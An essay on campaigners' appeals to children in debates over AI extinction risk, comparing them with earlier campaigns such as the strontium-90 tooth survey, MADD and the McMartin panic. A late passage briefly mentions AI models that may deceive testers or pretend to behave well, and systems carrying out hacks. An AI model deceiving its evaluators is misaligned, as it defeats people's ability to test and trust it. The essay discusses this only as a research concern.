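The literary theorist Lee Edelman argues in *No Future* (2004) that all politics works like this. He says politicians of every party justify what they do by its benefit to the Child, capitalized because he means a symbol of innocence and the future, not an actual child. He calls this reproductive futurism. Anyone who opposes a policy made in the Child's name seems to oppose the future itself, so there is no respectable opposing side. Edelman says the role of opponent falls to queer people, whom others see as a threat to the future because they don't have children in the approved way. He urges them to accept that role and refuse the whole political order.

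The New Inquiry's *Against a Dream Deferred* shows how awkward disagreement is in practice. Its writer likes children, and even asks to hold strangers' babies, but writes "I'm not fighting for the children" and admits that few people will find the position palatable.

Edelman's argument applies best to the appeal to innocent children and less well to the rest of the debate. Nina, whose lost tooth Yudkowsky wrote about, is an actual child, and extinction would also kill every adult, including those who have no interest in the Child. Opponents of a ban on superintelligence usually want to argue that the forecast is wrong or that children will have better lives with AI, not to reject the future, so Edelman's refusal doesn't help them make either argument.

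Other scholars have questioned the theory itself. Power (2009), in *Non-Reproductive Futurism*, notes that many of Edelman's examples come from the Christian right and asks whether politics contains nothing else. Brenkman, in *Queer Post-Politics*, admires Edelman's analysis of the innocent child as an icon of American culture but denies that psychoanalysis, on which Edelman relies, can support a theory of politics. The published attacks on extinction warnings in September 2026 support both scholars, since they show that an opposing side existed. But the critics of the warnings mostly disputed the forecast or the motives behind it, which are much easier to attack in public than the idea that a child's safety comes before everything else.

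A cruder version of Edelman's complaint is familiar from *The Simpsons*. In a 1996 episode, the minister's wife, Helen Lovejoy, begs the mayor to think of the children during a panic about bears, and the line became a standard joke about politicians who have run out of arguments. John Meany and Kate Shuster's 2002 handbook for student debaters treats the appeal as a fallacy. In their example, a speaker concedes that a missile defence plan has its critics but, instead of answering them, asks whether someone will please think of the children.

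A warning about extinction can mention children without committing the "think of the children" fallacy, because whether they will die is the subject under discussion. A campaigner does commit it by answering a question about how a ban could be enforced abroad with "Would you gamble with my daughter's life?" Critics can also avoid an argument by quoting Helen Lovejoy, the Simpsons character who pleads "Won't somebody please think of the children?" Quoting her at Yudkowsky doesn't show that he is wrong about AI. In 1914, campaigners in the United States asked people to think of the children because children were working in bad conditions, and a quip would not have answered them.

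### Who gets a hearing

When a debate is about children, people tend to listen more to parents, and especially to mothers. Kinder's suggested name for a campaign, "Mothers Against Catastrophic Risk", relies on this. Parents sometimes deserve this attention because of what they have seen. Michele Jawando told Motherly, a parenting website, that parents made "the biggest breakthrough" in understanding what social media was doing, because they were watching it happen to their own children. No parent has observed a superintelligence, so being a mother gives Kinder no special knowledge of how likely extinction is. It does give her a strong claim to be heard on how much risk companies may impose on her children. Listeners can easily confuse that claim with knowledge of the odds, and feel that disagreeing with a mother about the odds means denying her right to protect her family.

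People without children have the opposite problem. A childless woman who opposes a ban may hear that she would understand if she were a mother. If she supports it, organisers may prefer to have a mother speak. Yet extinction would kill her too, and she would have to live under any ban. She may also be the only person at the meeting who feels able to ask about the ban's drawbacks. If she does, she may be the least likely to get a fair hearing.

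Some children get less attention than others. *What Future?*, a reply to Edelman, argues that the symbolic Child is always white, and that children of colour do not receive the protection the symbol is supposed to bring. Extinction would kill children of every colour, but advocates choose which child to describe, and they may forget families whose main worry is different. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office where the crowd was mostly male and nearly all white. It quotes Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and trains people to make videos about AI safety, asking of those who speak for everyone, "how do you know how I feel?" A mother in a country short of doctors might reasonably wonder whether anyone in such a crowd, when it says "our children", had considered what delaying medical AI would mean for hers.

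Journalists also often ask people who build AI about their own families, presumably to get more candid answers than a press office would give. In *Raising Kids in the Age of AI*, Xu discusses a newspaper article for which AI executives were asked what they tell their children about the jobs of the future. Jaime Teevan, Microsoft's chief scientist, recommended flexibility and critical thinking. The advice is sensible, but the question already assumes that the children will grow up and need jobs.

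Altman's calm reply in *The AI Doc* that he was "expecting in March" got something between a laugh and a gasp from the Sundance audience, according to Silverstein. His reply is weak evidence about AI. A man who thought there was a 10 percent chance of extinction could still decide to have a child, as Wise argues, and one who thought the chance was zero might be wrong. Altman also had no good answer. If he had said he was terrified, people would have asked why he was still running OpenAI, while sounding calm made him seem complacent or dishonest. A colleague with no children could not have answered at all. It would be fairer and more informative to ask what chance of extinction he expects and what would make him stop.

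### Children on the other side

Altman used his expected child to reassure people, and others who favour AI also talk about children. Two weeks after Coxon's resignation, TIME, which had published Yudkowsky's essay, ran Karnal and Kreiter's opinion piece *What We Tell Our Kids About AI* (2026). They worry that people are so consumed by what might go wrong with AI that they stop noticing "what is beginning to go right".

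The most direct rival to the appeal is the claim that delaying AI will deprive sick people of cures. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026) makes a general case for AI in medicine, noting that infectious disease caused about a third of American deaths in 1900. Rational Optimist Society's *Your body’s check engine light is flashing* is more personal. It describes a girl called Rayne, whose doctors give her 12 to 18 months to live, and then discusses the advances AI is making in medicine.

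In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the Cancer Journey*, a father describes using AI to help his son, who has Burkitt leukaemia, a cancer that can double in size in 24 hours. His testimony is as sincere as that of parents who fear superintelligence, and he knows more about his subject than most of them know about theirs. But he used existing models, which a ban on training more powerful ones need not take away. His experience is therefore a much weaker argument against a pause than against banning chatbots from hospitals, where it is a strong one.

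The argument from cures has the same structure as the appeal, and each step is open to doubt. It assumes that AI would find the cure, that it would do so before the child dies, and that the proposed limits would prevent this. Both arguments also concern many of the same future systems. In *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, Demsas (2026) asks whether people would even want an AI powerful enough to cure cancer.

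People affected by illness don't all accept that argument. *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* is by a 35-year-old AI professor who recently had her ovaries removed because of her high risk of cancer. Her former mentor, Dario Amodei, has predicted that superhuman AI could cut cancer deaths by 95 percent. She would gain more than most people if he were right, but she still wants AI to slow down. Emilia Javorsky, whose father died of cancer, reviewed the medical literature to see how far treatment had advanced since then. She explains her doubts in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer*. Campaigners on either side who assume that every patient or parent must agree with them are mistaken.

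Rival appeals can bring back an argument that had been left out. If another parent at the school meeting has a daughter with an incurable disease, the father at the back can speak up for medical research without seeming to treat anyone's child as expendable. But if one parent describes a healthy boy, the other describes a sick girl, and neither says anything more, the audience still doesn't know which danger is greater. Most people will probably side with the child who is more like their own. Since most children are healthy, that would usually be the boy, however strong the case for the girl's side was.

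Numbers would help, because both appeals are about children's lives. Counting only children, a pause saves more lives than it costs if

(fall in the chance of extinction) × (children alive) > (children who die because of the delay)

There are about two billion children in the world. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's pause would cause the deaths of a million children whom AI would otherwise have saved. On average, the pause would still prevent more children's deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 2,000. A five-year pause that caused five million such deaths would have to lower the chance by more than 1 in 400. Somebody who accepts Hubinger's estimate may think that is easily achievable, while somebody who thinks a pause would only let less careful developers take the lead may expect it to leave the chance unchanged or raise it. They can argue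 about what a pause would do without either denying that the other cares about children.

### Fear and force

Most people think that a parent may use force against an attacker who is about to kill their child, if nothing else will stop him. A frightened person who hears that AI companies are about to kill their child might reach the same conclusion about the people who run them. The comparison fails because the danger is neither certain nor immediate, there are lawful ways to oppose it, and injuring one executive would not stop several companies in several countries. But a speaker who describes the deaths as certain and imminent, and says that politics has failed, leaves out most of these reasons for restraint.

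The worry became more pressing on 10 April 2026, when somebody attacked Altman's San Francisco home with an incendiary device, injuring nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old man. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that in July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing. The charges were still unproven then, and new details about his mental health emerged in court that day.

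No published evidence connects the attack to appeals about children. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, report that, according to court papers, the suspect was carrying a document about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". They report nothing in it about children. If the document is his, fear of extinction was among his stated reasons, which should concern anyone who spreads that fear. But the document doesn't show that he would have acted differently if campaigners had never mentioned children.

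Campaign groups condemned the attack immediately. Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that both groups condemned the violence and said the suspect had never been a member. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he had joined its public online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, one of which moderators found ambiguous enough to warn him about. It adds that he had no role in the group and attended none of its events.

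The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reports some critics' complaint that people who warn of extinction condemn violence mainly because it doesn't work, rather than because it is wrong. The complaint has some force, since a person who rejects violence only because it would backfire might change their mind if they thought it would succeed. But it is unfair to PauseAI, whose statement says that everyone deserves to be safe, "including Sam Altman and his loved ones."

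PauseAI also argues that frightened people will look for something to do, and that without a peaceful movement there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". Transformer agrees that organising gives people a better outlet, and notes that decades of dire warnings about the climate have not produced a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. That record is somewhat reassuring, but it may not carry over to AI, because climate campaigners seldom say that a few named companies will kill everyone within ten years.

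Careless talk from campaigners is still a risk. John Sherman, who took up the cause after reading Yudkowsky's TIME essay, wants the movement to seek out people who are worried about their kids. According to Transformer, the Center for AI Safety parted ways with him about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want AI shut down. A listener who was already desperate might not have understood them that way.

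A few hours after the attack, Altman published a photograph of his husband and their toddler, hoping it would dissuade the next attacker. It was reasonable for him to ask people not to firebomb his house, but the same post also complained about a recent magazine profile of him. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reports that he called the article "incendiary" and recalled someone telling him that it had made things more dangerous for him. A journalist who read this under a picture of a small child might hesitate to criticise Altman again, even if her facts were right. He may not have intended that effect, just as the mother at the school meeting didn't intend to silence anyone.

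### An appeal that people can turn down

The mother could make disagreement much easier by adding a little to what she says. She could tell the meeting, "I think there's about a one-in-ten chance that AI kills my son before he grows up. I'd like you to write to your senator and ask for a ban on superintelligence. I know you love your children too, and if you think I've got the odds wrong, or that a ban would do more harm than good, please tell me."

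Stating a probability lets people dispute the number, or accept it and weigh it against the downsides of a ban. Naming the action lets them share her fear but reject her remedy, and it gives the most frightened listener something lawful to do that evening. The appeal's last sentence matters most to the father at the back, because he learns from it that he can object without anyone thinking he is a bad parent.

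By these standards, Yudkowsky's essay does better than its reputation suggests. It names the policies he wants and doesn't shame doubters, though it gives no probability. Harris's high-school remark includes neither a probability nor a request. "If you loved your children, you would sign this" would fail even with a probability and a well-drafted petition, because it shames people who doubt the claim.

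A speaker who invites objections has to put up with them. The father might answer that the chance of extinction is nearer one in a thousand, and a ban could delay a drug his niece is waiting for. The mother may think he is wrong on both points, but she can ask him where he got his figure.

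## Earlier campaigns that spoke for children

Campaigners frightened parents with warnings about dangers to children long before anyone worried about superintelligence, and scientists and historians have since checked some of those warnings. Sincere, frightened parents have been right about some dangers and terribly wrong about others, and comparing these cases helps in judging warnings about AI. A few famous cases can't show how often an appeal to parents goes with sound judgment, however, because people remember the triumphs and scandals and forget the campaigns that came to nothing.

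### Strontium-90 in children's teeth

In the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons in the open air. UNC's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* explains that fallout from the Nevada tests blew east towards St. Louis, fell on pastures with the rain, and reached children through milk. The fallout contained strontium-90, which can cause cancer and which the body stores in bones and teeth because it is chemically similar to calcium.

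In December 1958, a group of St. Louis scientists and doctors began asking parents for their children's baby teeth so that a laboratory could measure the strontium in them. The physician Louise Reiss ran the survey, and women volunteers organised "Tooth Roundups" in local schools, according to Missouri Encyclopedia. The group collected more than 250,000 teeth, according to The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014). The federal Public Health Service paid for the laboratory, although other parts of the government were defending the nuclear tests.

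The survey reported only that children were absorbing fallout and that those born later had absorbed more. People could accept these findings without sharing a mother's fear. Reiss published early results in the journal *Science* in November 1961, so other scientists could examine the methods, and researchers in Czechoslovakia also measured strontium in baby teeth.

It is less clear how much the tooth survey contributed to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Appendix credits the survey with persuading President Kennedy to sign. The Week's *Louise Reiss, 1920–2011* reports that Kennedy telephoned Reiss's home in 1961 and asked to speak to her. History News Network makes the more cautious claim that Kennedy was already seeking a treaty and that the uproar over children influenced him.

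The survey's best-known result cannot have affected the treaty. Children born in St. Louis in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950, and UNC presents this as something Kennedy and the Senate knew. But children start losing their baby teeth at about six, so nobody could have collected those teeth until the late 1960s. In 1963, Kennedy could have known only about the earlier, smaller increases.

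Kennedy had other reasons to want a ban. Negotiations had begun in 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. The treaty also needed the agreement of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who did not answer to American voters. The survey may have mattered more in the Senate, which had to approve the treaty. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports that Louise Reiss's husband Eric, also a physician, testified there about the results. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

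In July 1963, arguing for the partial nuclear test ban treaty, Kennedy told the country that governments could not be indifferent to "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones". He conceded that the number of such children might seem small beside natural hazards, but said it was not a statistical issue and that even one malformed baby should concern everyone. Taken literally, that principle would rule out hospital X-rays. The treaty was still sensible, because it removed most of the fallout and did little to limit either military, since the United States and the Soviet Union could go on testing underground.

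Later evidence supports the campaign. The strontium-90 in children's teeth fell by half in four years, according to PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage*. The damage to health is harder to measure, and researchers at Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health are still following the tooth donors, who are now elderly. In 1997, the National Cancer Institute studied radioactive iodine, another component of the Nevada fallout that reached children in milk. Its figures implied between about 11,000 and 212,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer, which suggests that parents were right to worry about the milk, though strontium may not have been its most harmful contaminant.

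In 1969, the physicist Ernest Sternglass greatly exaggerated the danger of fallout in an *Esquire* article called "The Death of All Children". He argued that a full-scale American missile defence could end the human race, because fallout from its warheads would kill the next generation of babies. He also blamed past nuclear tests for about 400,000 infant and foetal deaths. He reached that figure by comparing actual death rates with those expected if an earlier decline had continued, and attributing the difference to fallout. Arthur Tamplin, a government scientist who later became a fierce critic of official radiation limits, put the number at no more than about 4,000.

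### Women Strike for Peace, Dr Spock and the girl with the daisy

On 1 November 1961, two days after the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever tested, about 50,000 women marched in 60 American cities. The organisers, Women Strike for Peace, presented themselves as ordinary mothers, and slogans such as "Pure Milk, Not Poison" referred to the danger that the tooth survey was measuring. Scientists who questioned the tests risked their careers, but the women's respectability protected them. When a congressional committee that hunted for Communists summoned members of the group in December 1962, women filled the room with babies and flowers, and newspapers mocked the congressmen.

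Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later gave Women Strike for Peace, the campaign group SANE and the chemist Linus Pauling the main credit for moving the president towards the treaty, ahead of the government's arms-control officials. Wiesner was well placed to judge, but he was assessing one man's motives and could not know what would have happened without the marches. He had also received information about the tooth study, so the women's protests and the scientific evidence were reaching the same office.

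In April 1962, SANE ran a full-page advertisement in *The New York Times* under the headline "Dr. Spock is worried." It showed Benjamin Spock, whose childcare manual was in millions of American homes, looking down at a small girl. Spock had at first been reluctant to join SANE, partly because he thought his job was to reassure parents. In the advertisement, he wrote that he worried less about past nuclear tests than about the prospect of endless further ones. His statement was fair, but the advertisement gave readers a trusted doctor's opinion and hardly any evidence. The United States resumed atmospheric testing nine days later.

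President Johnson's campaign aired the Daisy commercial, the most famous advertisement of the period, on 7 September 1964, more than a year after the treaty was signed and too late to affect it. The commercial shows a child counting as she picks petals off a flower, then a nuclear explosion. It never names Johnson's opponent, Barry Goldwater, and gives no reason to think he would start a war.

Five days later, the campaign showed a much less famous commercial in which a girl eats an ice cream. A woman explains that bomb tests used to put strontium-90 into children's food, that a treaty stopped the tests, and that Goldwater had voted against the treaty. This was true, and any viewer could look up the vote. The commercial still used a child to alarm parents, but it also gave them a fact about the candidate that was relevant to the danger.

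### Mothers Against Drunk Driving

Kinder's idea for a group called "Mothers Against Catastrophic Risk" follows the model of the American group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), which Candace Lightner founded in September 1980 after an intoxicated driver killed her 13-year-old daughter. Other parents have also copied the model. The Information profiled Mothers Against Media Addiction, which campaigns against social media, under a headline comparing it with the "mad moms" who stigmatised drunk driving.

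MADD claimed that drunk drivers were killing thousands of people and that the law hardly punished them. Both claims were easy to check because police could test a driver's blood and court records showed the sentences. The historian Barron Lerner writes in *How Americans Learned to Condemn Drunk Driving* that repeat offenders had killed children for decades and often received "little more than a slap on the wrist". They frequently pleaded guilty to traffic violations even after causing a death.

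The law changed quickly. InfluenceWatch's *Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD)* records that President Reagan gave the group a place on a national commission in 1982 and signed a law that year rewarding states for stricter alcohol limits. In 1984, Congress pressed every state to set the drinking age at 21. Alcohol-related road deaths fell from an estimated 30,000 in 1980 to 16,694 in 2004. Philanthropy Roundtable, which promotes charitable giving, puts the number of lives saved by 2015 at about 300,000.

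That total, like Sternglass's figure, is weak because it depends on a guess about how many people would have died otherwise. The starting point is also uncertain, because the federal road safety agency began reporting its data only in 1982, according to the North American Interfraternity Conference's *White Paper Drunk Driving Citations* (2022). Driving also became safer for sober people. *Behavioral Policies Teen Driving Safety*, an economics paper, reports that teenagers' deaths per mile driven had halved since 1983, and lists heavier and better-designed cars, air bags, seat belts and less drunk driving among the likely causes.

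Economists also disagree about which laws helped. An analysis by Darren Grant, described in Mother Jones' *Drunk Driving Followup Mystery Solved* (2017), found that drunk driving fell significantly in the 1980s and early 1990s, then levelled off, and that laws had a fairly modest effect. *Drunk Driving Legislation and Traffic Fatalities* finds that taking away drunk drivers' licences before trial saved lives, but finds no evidence that lowering the blood alcohol limit to 0.08 percent did. MADD had campaigned hard for that limit, and other researchers think it helped.

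A higher beer tax may have been one of the most effective measures against drunk driving, though few angry parents would think of it. *Alcohol Control Policies and Motor Vehicle Fatalities* estimates that road deaths between 1982 and 1988 would have been 11.5 percent lower if the beer tax had kept pace with inflation since 1951. Grief gave Lightner and the other mothers in MADD an excellent reason to want fewer drunk drivers on the road, but they still needed researchers to find out what would achieve that.

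If laws explain only part of the fall, a change in attitudes may explain much of the rest, and people usually credit MADD with that change. But Lerner attributes the new concern to several political and cultural developments that came together in the early 1980s. MADD was clearly right about the danger and probably saved many lives, though nobody can say whether it saved closer to 10,000 or 100,000.

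### A bedtime story about carbon dioxide

In October 2009, the British government broadcast a television advertisement in which a father reads his small daughter a picture book. In the story, adults' use of energy fills the sky with carbon dioxide, a rabbit weeps beside a dried-up river, and a dog sinks beneath a flood. The father reads that "the children of the land" will have to live with the consequences. The girl asks whether there is a happy ending, and a voice replies that it's up to us. Melon Farmers' *Climate Change Advert* (2010) reports that the campaign cost £6 million, and that officials chose a stronger approach because more than half the public thought climate change would not affect them.

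The campaign drew 939 complaints to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the industry's own regulator. Viewers said that the advertisement treated a disputed theory as fact, exaggerated the danger and upset children. The ASA rejected every complaint about the television version. It found that the major international bodies agreed that humans were changing the climate, and that no expert body disagreed (Prosser, 2010, *Complaints about Television Advertisement on Climate Change Rejected*). Broadcasters had also kept the advertisement away from children's programmes. According to a hostile report in The Register, *Ad industry OKs climate porn* (2010), the ASA decided that "the level of discomfort was proportionate to the risk".

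The ASA did uphold complaints about two newspaper advertisements, both quoted in *Advert overstates climate risks, says watchdog* (Clarke, 2010). In one, Jack and Jill find no water at the top of the hill because of a drought; in the other, three men are in a tub because of a flash flood. According to the text below, extreme weather "will become more frequent and intense". The ASA thought this wording should have been more tentative because it left out uncertainties in the scientific predictions. Ed Miliband, the minister responsible, replied that scientists thought the increase more than 90 percent likely, but agreed to make the nature of the prediction clear in future.

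Miliband's department therefore lost the argument because it used "will" when its evidence supported "very probably". The television script survived partly because its wording was more tentative. Ofcom's *Broadcast Bulletin, Issue 167* (2010) records that Clearcast, which checks commercials for broadcasters, had asked for conditional language, such as the line that "maybe they could save the land for the children."

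Ofcom, the communications regulator, dealt separately with 537 complaints that the advertisement was political. British law bans political advertising on television but exempts public service messages from government departments. Ofcom ruled that the advertisement narrowly qualified for this exemption. It told viewers little about what they could do, but Ofcom found that showing a girl turning off a light and inviting viewers to search online for more information was enough.

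The main scientific claim has held up well since then, and in July 2022 a British weather station recorded a temperature above 40°C for the first time. The advertisement's remedy, turning off a light, looks much weaker because it does very little to prevent flooding.

### When an advertiser may frighten people

These rulings apply a public standard for frightening messages. The industry's Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) writes the British code for print, posters, cinema and online advertising. Under rule 4.2, advertisers "must not cause fear or distress without justifiable reason". Even when they have a good reason, the fear should not be excessive. They also may not use a shocking claim or image merely to attract attention. The television and radio code, written by CAP's broadcasting counterpart, BCAP, also forbids exploiting the audience's fears.

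CAP's *Fear and distress* gives examples of how the ASA applies the rule. In 2022, it allowed a company selling fire safety products to ask people whether they had ever crawled out of a burning house or lost a loved one to a fire, because fires cause such harm and the products help. The same year, it ruled against a health insurer that said the National Health Service was at breaking point and dwelt on illnesses that might quickly get worse. In 2023, it ruled against a food supplement company that told people time was running out to prevent Alzheimer's disease. The claims about the product were false, and the urgency added to the fear.

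Good causes get some extra tolerance but must meet the same standard of proof. CAP's *Voluntary sector advertising* describes a 2024 Alzheimer's Society advertisement that said people with dementia die "again and again and again". The ASA accepted it as an accurate portrayal of the disease. But in 2013 it ruled against Cancer Research UK for sending threatening messages about cancer to people's homes in envelopes that barely identified the sender. Radiocentre's *Appeals To Fear* likewise gives public health and safety messages more latitude than commercial ones.

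This standard is more practical than the philosophers' definitions of manipulation in that the ASA does not have to decide whether an advertiser is sincere. It considers how the audience will understand the message, what evidence supports it, and whether that evidence justifies the level of fear. A poster that read "AI will kill your children" would very likely fail, since nobody could prove it. One stating that a senior Anthropic researcher puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent would be more likely to pass, since Hubinger did say so.

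But the ASA would find it harder to judge whether the fear was proportionate than it did for climate change in 2010, when it could point to an overwhelming scientific consensus. Estimates of the chance of extinction from AI range from almost 0% to almost 100%, so regulators would have to choose between experts or just require advertisers to acknowledge that experts disagree.

The code does not apply to magazine essays or speeches at school meetings, and it covers a campaign group's unpaid posts only if they ask for donations. On British television, the ban on political advertising would block an advert from a group seeking a law against superintelligence, regardless of how frightening its message was.

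### Two American panics

In September 1983, police in Manhattan Beach, California, wrote to about 200 families whose children had attended the McMartin preschool. The letter named a teacher, Ray Buckey, as a suspect and asked parents to question their children about sexual abuse. Interviewers at a child-abuse clinic then saw hundreds of children and concluded that about 360 of them were victims. Some children described secret tunnels, animal sacrifices and a teacher who could fly.

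The interviewers had produced much of this evidence. They told children what others had supposedly said, praised those who described abuse, and pressed those who denied it. Many therapists at the time believed that abused children often deny what happened, so they could take a denial as a sign of fear. In 1998, Sena Garven and colleagues tried some of the McMartin techniques on children aged three to six who had met a harmless visitor. The children agreed with 58 percent of false accusations against him, compared with 17 percent when interviewers only asked leading questions.

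Prosecutors charged seven people but convicted none. Buckey spent five years in jail before juries acquitted him of most charges and deadlocked on the rest. The case cost about $15 million. Similar accusations in other towns led to convictions. Fran and Dan Keller, who ran a day-care centre in Texas, spent 21 years in prison. A court freed them after a doctor who had testified to physical evidence of abuse admitted he had been wrong. Some of the children grew up believing they had suffered tortures that never happened.

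In 1994, federal researchers reported on a survey of police, social workers and therapists that had turned up more than 12,000 accusations of ritual abuse. They found no solid evidence that an organised satanic network was behind any of them. The stories were easier to believe because child abuse is common and some day-care workers have committed it.

The other panic began with real crimes, including the 1981 abduction and murder of six-year-old Adam Walsh, whose parents became effective campaigners for missing children. Dairies printed children's photographs on milk cartons, and campaigners and politicians often said that strangers abducted 50,000 American children a year. In 1985, *The Denver Post* found that most missing children were runaways or had been taken by a parent in a custody dispute. A Justice Department study later estimated that strangers committed 200 to 300 kidnappings a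 year of the kind parents dreaded, so the popular figure was about 200 times too high.

The Walshes and Lightner had each lost a child to a real danger. Their grief was equally good evidence that such deaths happen, but not of how often. There was a reliable count of drunk-driving deaths early on, whereas the number for abductions spread for several years before a newspaper checked it. In the meantime, many parents learned to fear strangers, though a missing child was far more likely to be with the other parent than with a stranger.

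### How warnings about AI compare

The tooth survey and MADD both dealt with something outsiders could measure and others could check, and a specific change in the law would reduce the danger. None of this was true of the McMartin accusations. Warnings about extinction fall somewhere between these cases.

Nobody can observe human extinction before it happens, so campaigners who warn of it can't cite a death toll as MADD did. They would have none to cite even if they were right, so the lack of one isn't evidence against their warnings. Anyone who waited to see human extinction before trying to prevent it would never act. Campaigners against full-scale nuclear war had the same difficulty, although the bombing of Hiroshima had shown what one weapon could do to a city.

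The strontium survey is a useful comparison because it also measured something other than deaths, namely children's exposure to radioactive material. Scientists already knew from other people, such as factory workers who had swallowed radium paint, that such material in the bones could cause cancer. AI researchers can likewise measure how long a model can work alone or whether it deceives its testers, and companies have disclosed hacks that their own systems carried out. But no earlier case shows how advanced these abilities must be for a system to kill everyone. The link between the measurements and extinction still depends on argument, and experts disagree about it most.

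When AI insiders say that what they have seen frightens them, the public has to take much of it on trust, because outsiders can check only part of it. The St. Louis group could build its own laboratory because federal health grants paid for it, and parents donated the teeth. Outside AI researchers can test any released model, but they need permission to examine the most powerful ones before release, and few could afford to build their own.

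Advocates should also be careful about the reasoning that went badly wrong at McMartin, where interviewers treated a child's denial as a possible sign of abuse, so almost nothing could count against the accusation. People who fear AI sometimes argue that a well-behaved model may only be pretending. This worry is reasonable because a capable system with the wrong aims would have a motive to pretend, and researchers can look for signs of it inside the model. But if advocates treat bad behaviour as proof of danger and good behaviour as proof of pretence, no test could reassure anyone. They can avoid this by saying in advance what results would lower their estimate of the danger.

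Some AI campaigns name a specific remedy. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* asks for a ban on developing superintelligence, which is about as specific as a ban on atmospheric tests. Others don't explain how the remedy relates to the danger. In November 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute launched an advertisement, intended for cinemas, saying that superintelligence threatens everything people love. A LessWrong user, rcc (2026), who approves of emotional appeals in principle, objected in *rcc's Shortform* that the advertisement doesn't define superintelligence or explain why it would kill anyone. rcc argued that it would convince viewers only that extinction is bad, which they already believed. Another user thought the advertisement was fine because many people already distrust AI companies and have heard that AI might kill everyone.

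Kinder's proposed name has a similar problem. Unlike "drunk driving", which is a specific act that a person can stop immediately, "catastrophic risk" could refer to anything from a pandemic to an asteroid, so mothers who joined would still have to agree on what to ask for.

Even a well-chosen ban on superintelligence would be harder to evaluate than the nuclear test ban. After 1963, scientists could watch the strontium in children's teeth fall and know that the treaty was working. If governments banned superintelligence and everyone survived, that would not show whether the ban had saved them, as supporters would say, or there had never been any danger, as opponents would say.
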